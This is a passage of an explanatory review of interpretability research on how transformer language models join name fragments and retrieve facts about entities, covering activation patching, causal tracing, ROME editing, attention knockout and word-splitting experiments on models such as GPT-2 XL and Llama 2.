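# How transformers build representations of entities across their layers: evidence from patching and from decoding hidden states

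## Tokens, layers and the problem of multi-token names

A large language model is a neural network that receives a text and predicts how it continues. Most are transformers, which have a stack of layers that repeatedly revise a set of vectors, one for each piece of the text. Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023 and interpretability researchers often study, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector for one piece of text after a given layer is called a hidden state. Much of interpretability research is about what hidden states contain and how the model uses them.

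Names are a good test case for how transformers represent entities. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has turned a string of letters into something that stands for one particular tower. The model receives the name as several tokens rather than a single item, and many such tokens mean nothing by themselves.

### How a tokenizer cuts a name

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these fragments, or tokens, before the network processes it. Its vocabulary is fixed, at about 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 and 128,000 for Llama 3. Developers usually settle the vocabulary before training by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. Common words therefore stay whole, while rarer ones are split. Because the cuts depend on frequency, they can look absurd.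 *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer cuts into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" makes two tokens with a capital letter and four without.

Tokenizers split people's names too. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Italian sprinter "Pietro Mennea", whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Nothing about running or Italy follows from "nea". Pieces that are real words can also mislead, as "pat" and "rolling" do for "patrolling". The network has to learn during training to connect a group of tokens with the thing it names.

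It also has to do so from left to right. The models discussed here are autoregressive, so the hidden state at one position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the state at "Diana" cannot draw on "Wales" in any layer. The model has not read the whole name until its final token, the last subject token, so most experiments on entities look there. Feucht and colleagues explain that a model cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space" before "Needle" arrives, because the text might be heading for "Space Jam" or "Space Station".

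This is a strong tendency with exceptions. Feucht and colleagues note that a model may already represent the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff", since the name is frequent and few others begin that way. The last subject token can also carry information from any text before the name. For example, a sentence about the royal family could make clear who "Diana" is before the title appears. Some experimenters avoid this by giving the model only the name.

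### What one layer adds

Before the first layer, the model looks up a stored vector for each token, its embedding. At this stage the vector for "nea" carries no trace of "Piet". Each layer then adds two vectors to the one it received. Leaving out normalization and bias terms, Geva and colleagues write the update for position $i$ at layer $\ell$ in a form equivalent to

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

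where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state, $a_i^{\ell}$ the output of the attention layer and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of the feed-forward layer (many papers call this part the MLP). Because every layer adds to what is already there, researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. Something that one layer writes into it remains available many layers later, unless a layer in between cancels it.

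Attention consists of several heads working side by side. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, then adds up the transformed hidden states from those positions in proportion to the weights:

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} \sum_{c \le i} A_{ic}^{\ell,j}\, h_c^{\ell-1}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,j}$$

Here $A_{ic}^{\ell,j}$ is the weight that head $j$ gives to position $c$, and the matrix $W_{VO}^{\ell,j}$ determines what the head passes on from that position. The condition $c \le i$ is the left-to-right rule, which the model enforces by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, making their weights zero.

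The feed-forward layer has no sum over positions:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\!\left(W_I^{\ell}\left(a_i^{\ell} + h_i^{\ell-1}\right)\right)$$

The MLP multiplies the vector at position $i$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers usually call the entries of the intermediate vector neurons. Because $\sigma$ is nonlinear, a neuron's response to two fragments together can be more than the sum of its responses to each.

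So only attention can bring "Piet" to the position of "nea", and a feed-forward layer can then work on the mixture. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer maps the mix of the two to a higher score for "Prize". Real circuits are messier. In the attention formula, $W_{VO}$ changes the information being moved, so attention can also do some computing, and it is only roughly right that attention moves information and feed-forward layers compute. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, attention and the feed-forward layer run in parallel and the feed-forward layer receives only $h_i^{\ell-1}$, so a fragment that attention fetches in one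 layer doesn't reach a feed-forward layer until the next.

Geva and colleagues count layers from 1, while Feucht and colleagues count from 0 and number the embedding −1. "Layer 1" is therefore the first layer for Geva and the second for Feucht, which matters when the whole process under study may take only a handful of layers. Each layer number below comes with its paper's convention.

### Joining, identifying, retrieving

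"Building a representation of an entity" can mean at least three things. The model may join the fragments of a word or name into a representation of the whole, which researchers call detokenization. It may identify which entity the text refers to. It may also retrieve facts about that entity and add them to the hidden state at the last subject token, a process called subject enrichment.

Joining a name's tokens, identifying the entity it refers to and representing facts about that entity are different things. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, point out that "Diana" might be the princess, a generic first name or the Roman goddess of the hunt. If a tokenizer keeps "Diana" whole, the model has no tokens to join but still has to work out which Diana is meant. "Northeastern" is split into four tokens that need joining,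 but it doesn't refer to a particular person or place. A model might also have identified the princess at some layer without the hidden state there containing her year of birth.

Different experiments study joining, identification and retrieval. The cleanest work on joining uses ordinary words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) takes words that a tokenizer represents as one token, splits them artificially, and compares the result with what the model computes for the intact word. It excludes names that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no intact version to compare with, so its findings about words like "table" extend to names like "Pietro Mennea" only by inference. Evidence on identification comes largely from decoding hidden states into text. In the best-known case, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) decoded the state at "Wales"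 layer by layer, and the descriptions moved from a country to a royal title to Diana herself. To study retrieval, Geva and colleagues searched the hidden state at an entity's last token for words associated with that entity.

The layer equation doesn't require the operations to be separate or to happen in order. One feed-forward layer could contribute to all of them at once, and if a model has identified the Eiffel Tower by the token "iff", retrieval could begin before the last tokens of the name.

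### Activation patching

Much of the causal evidence comes from activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal vector in one run of a model with the vector from another run and observes what changes. Papers also call this causal tracing or interchange intervention, sometimes with small differences in method. Patching takes three runs. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris", and the researcher saves its internal vectors from this source run. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". In the third run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites its vector at one layer and position with the one saved from the source run. The Colosseum run is the receiving run, which other papers call the target, destination or base run. If the prediction shifts towards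 "Paris", the transplanted vector was enough to carry some of the difference between the two landmarks.

To say how far it shifts, researchers score the unpatched runs and the patched one on the same scale and compute the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{receiving}}{\text{source} - \text{receiving}}$$

Busigin and Pinter score a late hidden state by how closely its direction matches that of the state for the source run's word when that word is intact, with 1 for a perfect match. In one set of their experiments, the receiving run scored about 0.43 before any patching and the source run about 0.95. If a patch raised the receiving run's score to 0.71, it would gain 0.28 of a possible 0.52, or about 54 per cent. By this measure, a patch with no effect gets 0 per cent, one that fully reproduces the source's result gets 100 per cent, and a harmful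 one can get a negative percentage.

Two patches can each have little effect alone but a large effect together, so it would be wrong to conclude that 54 per cent of the information is in the patched vector. In the toy "Nobel Peace" circuit, the neuron activates only when the signals for both words are present. If the receiving prompt is two random words, restoring only the head's signal about "Nobel" changes nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. *PatchLens* treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. That inference is unjustified in this circuit, and may well be unjustified for a name whose fragments all matter.

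Patching can also go in the other direction, with vectors from the random words overwriting one component at a time in the intact "Nobel Peace" run. In this case, damage to any of the components breaks the completion. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish between restoring a behaviour, which shows that a component was sufficient in that setting, and breaking it, which shows that the component was necessary. Neither finding implies the other. Redundancy can also make an important head look minor, because some models have backup heads that become active when another head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

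The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. A patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate components that handle which leader is meant, but it will miss those that determine that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one. Some researchers add random noise to the name's embeddings instead of swapping the name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored feed-forward outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL and found that the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped names. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that normal text doesn't produce, and they recommend swapping names.

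The choice between measuring logits, which are a token's raw scores, and measuring probabilities also matters. A component that raises a token's logit by 2 may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda, and Heimersheim and Nanda, prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the two competing answers, "Paris" and "Rome". However, a patch that merely damages the model can increase this difference by lowering the logit for "Rome", which can be mistaken for progress towards "Paris".

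### Decodable, stored, used

Suppose a researcher takes the hidden state at "Spain" and inserts it into a second prompt that asks for the largest city of a country, and the model answers "Madrid". This shows only that "Madrid" can be decoded from the state with the help of the computation that follows. The state may have held only the identity of the country, and the later layers could have added the city from the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and stores in its weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that, in their own method, the patched state need not store everything that is decoded from it. The patch does guarantee that the original prompt contributes nothing further once the state has been inserted.

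The original prompt can still influence the decoded answer through the hidden state. Successors to *Patchscopes* also put hidden states into words, and *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the possibility that a state preserves the input text well enough for the decoding model to reconstruct it and answer from that. The answer would then be evidence about the prompt and the decoding model's knowledge, but hardly any evidence about what the inspected model had computed.

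The claim that a state stores information is stronger, because it means the vector already contains the information before any further layer contributes. A simple reader such as a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) can support this claim better than a whole language model can, because it contains less knowledge of its own. But a probe trained on countries and their largest cities might learn the pairing from its training examples. "Stored" also has a second meaning in this literature. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ask where a model stores its facts, and they mean where in the weights. The weights hold a fact about Spain whether or not anyone mentions Spain, while a hidden state exists only while the model processes a particular text.

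A hidden state can contain information that makes no difference to the model's answer, and patching is the most direct way to test whether the model uses it. For example, the state at the name of the Colosseum in an Italian sentence may well reveal the language, but the model might name the same city if the sentence were in English. A successful patch shows that the rest of the network can use a vector in the receiving run. Testing whether the network relies on that vector in an ordinary run requires the opposite patch, which replaces the vector in that run. A state can also matter to the model even when a decoder recovers little from it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that methods that convert hidden states directly into vocabulary words do badly in the early layers, where the researchers expect the model to be combining the tokens of its input.

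## Removing and restoring internal states during factual recall

To complete a factual prompt, a model has to move information about the name from its tokens to the end of the prompt. In 2022 and 2023, two research groups traced this process in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Together, their papers suggested that feed-forward layers add facts about an entity to the hidden state at its last token, and that attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Much of the later research on entities starts from this account, although other researchers soon questioned parts of it.

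### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used the version of activation patching with noise, which they called causal tracing. Their source run, on the intact prompt, is the clean run. In the receiving run, which they call the corrupted run, random noise on the embeddings of the subject's tokens makes it hard for the model to tell which entity the prompt is about. They then repeat the corrupted run with one clean hidden state restored, at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. If $o$ is the correct answer, the indirect effect of that state is

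$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ h_i^{\ell}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

where $P_*(o)$ is the answer's probability in the corrupted run and the other term is its probability after the restoration. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where a clean state helps.

The team used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise had three times the standard deviation of normal embeddings, because much weaker noise barely changed the answers. This noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, which the paper reports as a drop of 18.6 percentage points.

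Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt repairs the answer, which is no surprise because the model makes its prediction there. The discovery was a second site, at the last subject token in the middle layers. Restoring the output of just one attention or feed-forward layer had almost no effect, so for these components the researchers restored ten adjacent layers at a time. These are the peak average effects, with layers counted from 0:

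| Restored | Position | Peak layer | Gain in percentage points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten feed-forward outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | not given | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

The 8.7-point gain comes from the paper's main text. In its appendix, the probability rises to 15.0 per cent at that layer, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. The layer that matters most also varies from fact to fact. When the best layer was used for each fact, restoring one state at the last subject token raised the probability to 19.5 per cent on average, closing almost 60 per cent of the gap.

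Meng and colleagues also tested whether a restored state needs the later feed-forward layers to have its effect. They restored a clean state at the last subject token but kept the later feed-forward outputs at that position frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then no longer helped, while states from higher layers kept most of their effect. Freezing attention instead had no comparable effect. The feed-forward layers between the lowest and higher layers therefore seem to turn a state that identifies the subject into one that can produce the answer.

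But freezing attention is a poor test of whether the model needs attention to combine the tokens of a name. The name's other tokens are still noisy in that run, so attention at the last token could get little useful information from them even if it weren't frozen.

The last subject token isn't always decisive. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of "Windows Media Player", the important lookup happens at "Windows", and when it names the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the token "Electric" hardly matters. The model seems to guess where Madame de Montesson died mainly from the title "Madame". In these cases the model may not need to represent the whole name to answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it did.

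### How much the peak depends on the set-up

When Zhang and Nanda swapped names instead of adding noise, the peak around layer 16 hardly stood out across the 145 pairs of prompts they tested. They also offer some evidence that noise does more than remove information. In a task where GPT-2 small must identify which of two people receives a gift, they restored the output of one group of attention heads. This fully recovered the model's preference for the right person after a name swap, but recovered only about half of it after noise. They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

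Restoring several layers at once also makes the peak look sharper. When Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward layers one at a time, the peak was weak. Restoring neighbouring layers together had 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects, depending on the number of layers. The layers might jointly compute something that none of them can compute alone, or a block of clean outputs might keep corrupted information from spreading. Either way, the ten-layer results in the table don't show that any particular layer is important.

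The choice of metric may matter most for names with several tokens. Zhang and Nanda summed the feed-forward effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle tokens of the name. With swapped names, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by the second measure. The usual picture, in which nearly everything happens at the last subject token, is partly a result of measuring probability.

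### Does the fact sit where tracing points?

Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the middle feed-forward layers store facts in their weights, and tested this by changing the weights. A feed-forward layer ends in a matrix $W$ that turns the activations of its neurons into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treated this matrix as a memory in which a pattern of activations $k$, the key, retrieves an output $v$, the value, so that $Wk \approx v$.

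Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), averages the activations at the last subject token over a set of random lead-in texts to get the key $k_*$. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and it changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The vector $\Lambda$ ensures that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary and helps limit damage to other memories. In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8 per cent of the time after editing with ROME, up from 22.2 per cent before. Because the edit targeted a layer in the range that tracing had identified, its success seemed to confirm the tracing result.

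In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results for individual facts predict which layers can be edited successfully. For 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they compared the share of the gap that tracing recovered at a layer with ROME's success at the same layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero in most other layers. For many facts the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 succeeded 99 per cent of the time on average.

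One reason for caution about the correlation is that ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Averaged over all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in success, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variance was still unexplained. Tracing predicted success little better even when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the name, which is almost what tracing does.

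Hase and colleagues still see a use for tracing. In their view, it helps find where hidden states carry information about a fact, which may not be where changing the weights would best alter the answer. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer could override what several others contribute. The tracing results at the last subject token therefore still count as evidence about entity representations, subject to the problems with noise and metrics, but ROME's success does little to support them.

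### Attention knockout

Causal tracing finds states that can repair an answer. It doesn't show when information from the name reaches the end of the prompt, and Geva and colleagues designed attention knockout to find out. Knockout applies the minus infinity that normally hides later positions to an earlier position $c$ as well, so that position $r$ cannot draw on it in that layer:

$$M_{rc}^{\ell,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

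Here $M$ is the matrix that the model adds to the attention scores of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. The method adds no noise and leaves the rest of the run intact. On about 1,200 prompts that each model completes correctly, the researchers blocked the last position from attending to either the subject or the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by" in "Beats Music is owned by"). They blocked this attention in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer could still pass through neighbouring layers.

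Blocking the last position's access to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its access to the relation tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject. This order held whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or later.

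Some of the damage from blocking attention was unrelated to the subject or the relation, because both models depend heavily on attention to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is. When Geva and colleagues left that token accessible, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent, though the order of the peaks stayed the same.

Another experiment blocked all but one token of the name in GPT-2 XL. The answer typically lost 50 to 100 per cent of its probability when the last subject token was among those blocked, but the prediction usually survived when that token was the one left open. This is better evidence than tracing for the special role of the last subject token, because the experiment doesn't corrupt the name.

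### Subject enrichment

To see what the state at the last subject token contains, Geva and colleagues converted it into a ranking of vocabulary words, using the step that normally turns a model's final hidden state into a prediction. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top words in layer 25 of GPT-2 XL included "Jr", "senior" and "Architects". By layer 40 they included "NHL", "Hockey" and "Canucks".

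To measure this over many entities, the researchers retrieved up to 100 Wikipedia paragraphs about each one and kept those that contained its exact name. After removing common words and short fragments, they had a set $A_s$ of about 1,100 candidate tokens for each subject $s$. With $T$ as the 50 highest-ranked tokens in a hidden state, they defined

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

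The rate at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, far higher than at other positions. Averaging the embeddings of the name's tokens gave a rate of only 4.1 per cent for GPT-2 XL and 11.5 per cent for GPT-J, so the tokens alone cannot account for the increase.

Geva and colleagues next tested which components add these words. They set the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward layers at the last subject token to zero and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early feed-forward layers cut the rate by about 88 per cent on average, whereas removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent. GPT-J showed similar trends. They concluded that early feed-forward layers are mainly responsible for subject enrichment. This places the retrieval of facts in earlier layers than the middle ones that Meng and colleagues had emphasised.

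The 88 per cent figure may overstate the role of the early layers as a store of facts. Setting outputs to zero can put a model into states it never encounters in normal use, and Zhang and Nanda point out that the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output in any task. Zeroing a block that includes that layer could lower the attributes rate simply by breaking the model. The small effect of zeroing attention also doesn't show that the model can do without the rest of the name, since attention in layers outside the block can still bring in that information.

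The attributes rate also measures association rather than knowledge, because a word counts as an attribute if it appears in the retrieved paragraphs, even if it is false of the subject. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". The right answer was often not near the top. In the cases where attention later extracted it, its average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000th, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000. The measure is good evidence that the state fills up with related words, but little evidence that a particular fact is among them.

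### One lookup or a sum of hints

The last step in Geva and colleagues' account is extraction. The last position already has information about the relation when it draws on the subject, and they suggest that it uses this information to query the subject's enriched state for the right attribute. They counted an extraction whenever the top-ranked word in an attention layer's addition to the last position matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward layers. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the rate for attention layers to 30.2 per cent.

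The next experiment tested whether extraction depends on enrichment of the subject's state. When later attention layers received the subject's state from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Using early-layer states for the other tokens reduced the rate less, which suggests that the model forms a usable representation of the relation in earlier layers than it does for the subject.

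Some attention heads contain the required facts in their own weights. In 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, at least one head has a matrix that maps a token of the subject directly to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". Such a head can produce "Apple" from a state that identifies the iPod even if that state doesn't contain the company's name, which makes enrichment hard to distinguish from extraction in these cases.

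Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less tidy process in the open model Pythia-2.8b. A model's logits are approximately a sum of contributions from its components, and they split each attention head's contribution further by the token it came from. On prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read mostly from the subject and raise the logits of its attributes, including "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads read from the relation and raise the logits of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". Mixed heads do both, and feed-forward layers raise the logits of many answers of the right type.

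The model outputs the correct answer because the subject and the relation both raise its score, so no single component has to pick out the right fact. Suppose, for illustration, that the subject adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then scores 4, while "Rome" and "Spain" score 2 each.

Some heads extract an attribute other than the one requested, which is the clearest evidence against a precise query. For example, a head that supplies a person's sport still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads hardly respond to the subject, since replacing the outputs of the most important ones didn't reduce performance on average. But mixed heads favour the correct attribute, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Chughtai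 and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and mostly one model, so their results don't rule out that attention also selects facts as Geva and colleagues proposed.

The additive account still includes subject enrichment, because the subject heads need a state from which they can read attributes. But it makes a correct answer weaker evidence that the model has built a detailed representation of the entity. A state that favours Italy only slightly may be enough to produce the correct answer if the rest of the prompt already favours countries.

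### Newer models

Research since 2025 has mostly found the same broad division of labour. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) used causal tracing on questions with several correct answers and again found that early feed-forward layers mattered most at the subject, while middle attention layers mattered most at the last token. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied attention knockout to English and non-English prompts. In both groups, subject and relation information reached the last position over the same range of layers, 10 to 20, rather than in two successive stages.

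The largest replication, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), found that the role of attention differs between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues tested 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts for each. When they restored clean outputs at the last subject token after adding noise, most GPT and Llama models showed the familiar peak in the early feed-forward layers. In Alibaba's Qwen models, early attention layers also had a large effect. DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Qwen or Llama models with further training, mostly showed the same pattern as the model they started from.

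A second test seemed to contradict this. Choe and colleagues restored a clean state but kept selected attention or feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, as Meng and colleagues had done. The table gives the resulting fall in the average indirect effect when they did this to the layer with the most concentrated effects:

| Model | Attention frozen | Feed-forward frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
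| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, attention hardly matters in Qwen. But when Choe and colleagues removed the outputs of five consecutive layers, early attention looked important again because the model produced far fewer words related to the subject. They trust this result more because attention can route information around a single frozen layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in their early attention layers.

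A different explanation fits all three results. Early attention may combine the fragments of the name, and the feed-forward layers may then retrieve the facts. Restoring clean attention outputs would help because they carry clean information about the earlier fragments. Freezing attention at its corrupted values would make little difference because those fragments are already noisy in that run. Removing attention from an intact run would impair recall because the last subject token would lack information about the rest of the name.

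*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had interpreted a similar pattern in GPT-J along these lines. It attributes the strong effect of the earliest attention layers to the model "recognizing and chunking" the name, and its test with frozen outputs suggests that attention is not important for recalling the facts. Meng and colleagues thought that GPT-J might have to concentrate this work in a layer or two because it has fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. The number of layers can't be the whole reason, since Choe and colleagues saw no clear attention effect in GPT-2 Small, which has only 12. They consider differences in architecture and in how the tokenizer splits the subject as possible causes, but regard the question as open.

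More recent evidence also makes it doubtful that Qwen works fundamentally differently. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared four models, including Qwen and Dream, which started from Qwen's weights but generates text by filling in masked tokens. In all four, the main early site was in the feed-forward layers at the last subject token, and removing those layers confirmed this. Early attention made a secondary contribution in Qwen and Dream. The peak at this feed-forward site was weaker in the masked diffusion models, where recall seems to be more spread out.

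If early attention mainly combines the tokens of a name, it should have a much smaller effect on names that are a single token. A wrong answer in a factual recall test could come from a failure to combine the tokens or a failure to retrieve the fact, so the test alone can't easily separate the two. Experiments that split ordinary words into fragments are therefore a useful complement.

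## Controlled experiments on words split into fragments

When researchers split an ordinary word into fragments, the hidden state for the intact word shows what the joined result should look like. They can therefore study how a model joins fragments without also testing whether it knows a fact. Busigin and Pinter's June 2026 study uses this comparison most fully, but earlier research had already suggested where and how the joining happens.

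### Evidence from 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify nearby tokens from a single hidden state. At most positions, the current and previous tokens gradually became harder to identify across the layers. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes stopped being able to identify them within the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes may soon fail to identify "Star" or even "Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and interpret it as a trace of the model forming a representation of the whole word or name. Single-token names didn't show the effect for the token before them, which suggests that erasure is related to combining tokens.

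"Erasure" may be too strong a word, because the preceding tokens can still be inferred from a state that represents *Star Wars*, even if a linear probe can no longer decode them. The effect also detects individual words poorly. Feucht and colleagues scored sequences by how far the probes' confidence in the right tokens fell between layers 1 and 9, with a penalty for drops that crossed the sequence's boundary. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9 per cent were multi-token words or named entities. But it found only 1.6 per cent of the multi-token words in those articles.

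Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the hidden state at a word's last fragment represents the whole word. They took words that Llama 2's tokenizer keeps whole, split them at random into two to five fragments, and checked which input embedding was closest to the last fragment's state. At layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80 per cent of cases. For words that the tokenizer always splits, they inserted the last fragment's state into a word-repetition prompt. The model produced the right word 64 per cent of the time with states from layers 5 to 7, but failed to produce 22.6 per cent of the words with states from any layer.

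Kaplan and colleagues suggest that those words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. The failures could also come from the method, because it gives the model a state from a later layer in place of an input embedding.

In the inner-lexicon account, attention first gathers information from the earlier fragments at the last one, and feed-forward layers then retrieve the word. Attention to the preceding fragment was indeed high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90 per cent. To test the retrieval step, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that decoded to the whole word. This affected about 5 per cent of layers. The share of words they could decode from the hidden state fell from 85 to 18 per cent. The test is partly circular, because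 they removed the outputs that decoded to the word and then checked whether the word could still be decoded from the hidden state.

A test with capital cities avoids that problem. When the researchers split country names in two, the model still named the capital 88 per cent of the time. Removing the outputs that decoded to the country lowered this to 41 per cent, while removing random outputs lowered it to 74 per cent. The model therefore seems to answer using the outputs that decode to the country.

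Some of the evidence for the attention step comes from weights alone. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the attention scores in the first layer of GPT-2's smallest version into six terms. One depends on which two tokens are involved, and only slightly on their positions:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W_{QK}\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

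Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and earlier tokens, $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head, and the denominator comes from normalization. Of the 50,257 tokens, "sap" and "Al" have the highest scores for "iens" in head 7, and they make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so this head also gives high scores to parts of names. Other terms, which depend on position, increase attention to nearby tokens. These weights show only which tokens the head tends to attend to, and Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model avoids joining a whole word such as "table" to the word before it.

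### Canonicity

Busigin and Pinter used 8,933 English words for Llama 2 7B. They measure how well the model reconstructs a word by its canonicity, the cosine similarity between the late hidden states for the split and intact versions:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\!\left(h^{30}_{\text{split}},\ h^{30}_{\text{intact}}\right)$$

Each state comes from the final token of its version at layer 30, the second-to-last layer (counting from 0). The final layer is less suitable because it reshapes the state to predict the next token.

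Canonicity correlates fairly well with the model's behaviour. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78 per cent of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24 per cent in the lowest fifth. The worst splits can look sensible to a person. After "advance|d", for example, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". After "ad|vanced", it continues much as it does after "advanced".

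The lowest fifth averages a canonicity of 0.65, and states for two different words that share a fragment can have a similarity above 0.4, so a canonicity of 0.5 doesn't mean that the model has half-reconstructed the word. A low score doesn't prove failure either, since the model could represent the right word with a vector that points in another direction.

### Sharing one fragment at a time

To separate the effects of attention and the feed-forward layers, Busigin and Pinter pair split words that share one fragment. In each pair, the model reconstructs one word well and the other badly, with canonicities at least 0.30 apart. They copy a component's output at the last position from the successful run into the failed one and measure how far the result moves towards the successful word.

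The words "po|or" and "err|or" end in the same fragment, but the model reconstructs "poor" well (0.91) and "error" badly (0.48). Both runs have the same embedding for "or" at the last position, and a feed-forward layer has no access to other positions. Any difference between the two runs at "or" must therefore start with attention bringing in information from "po" or "err".

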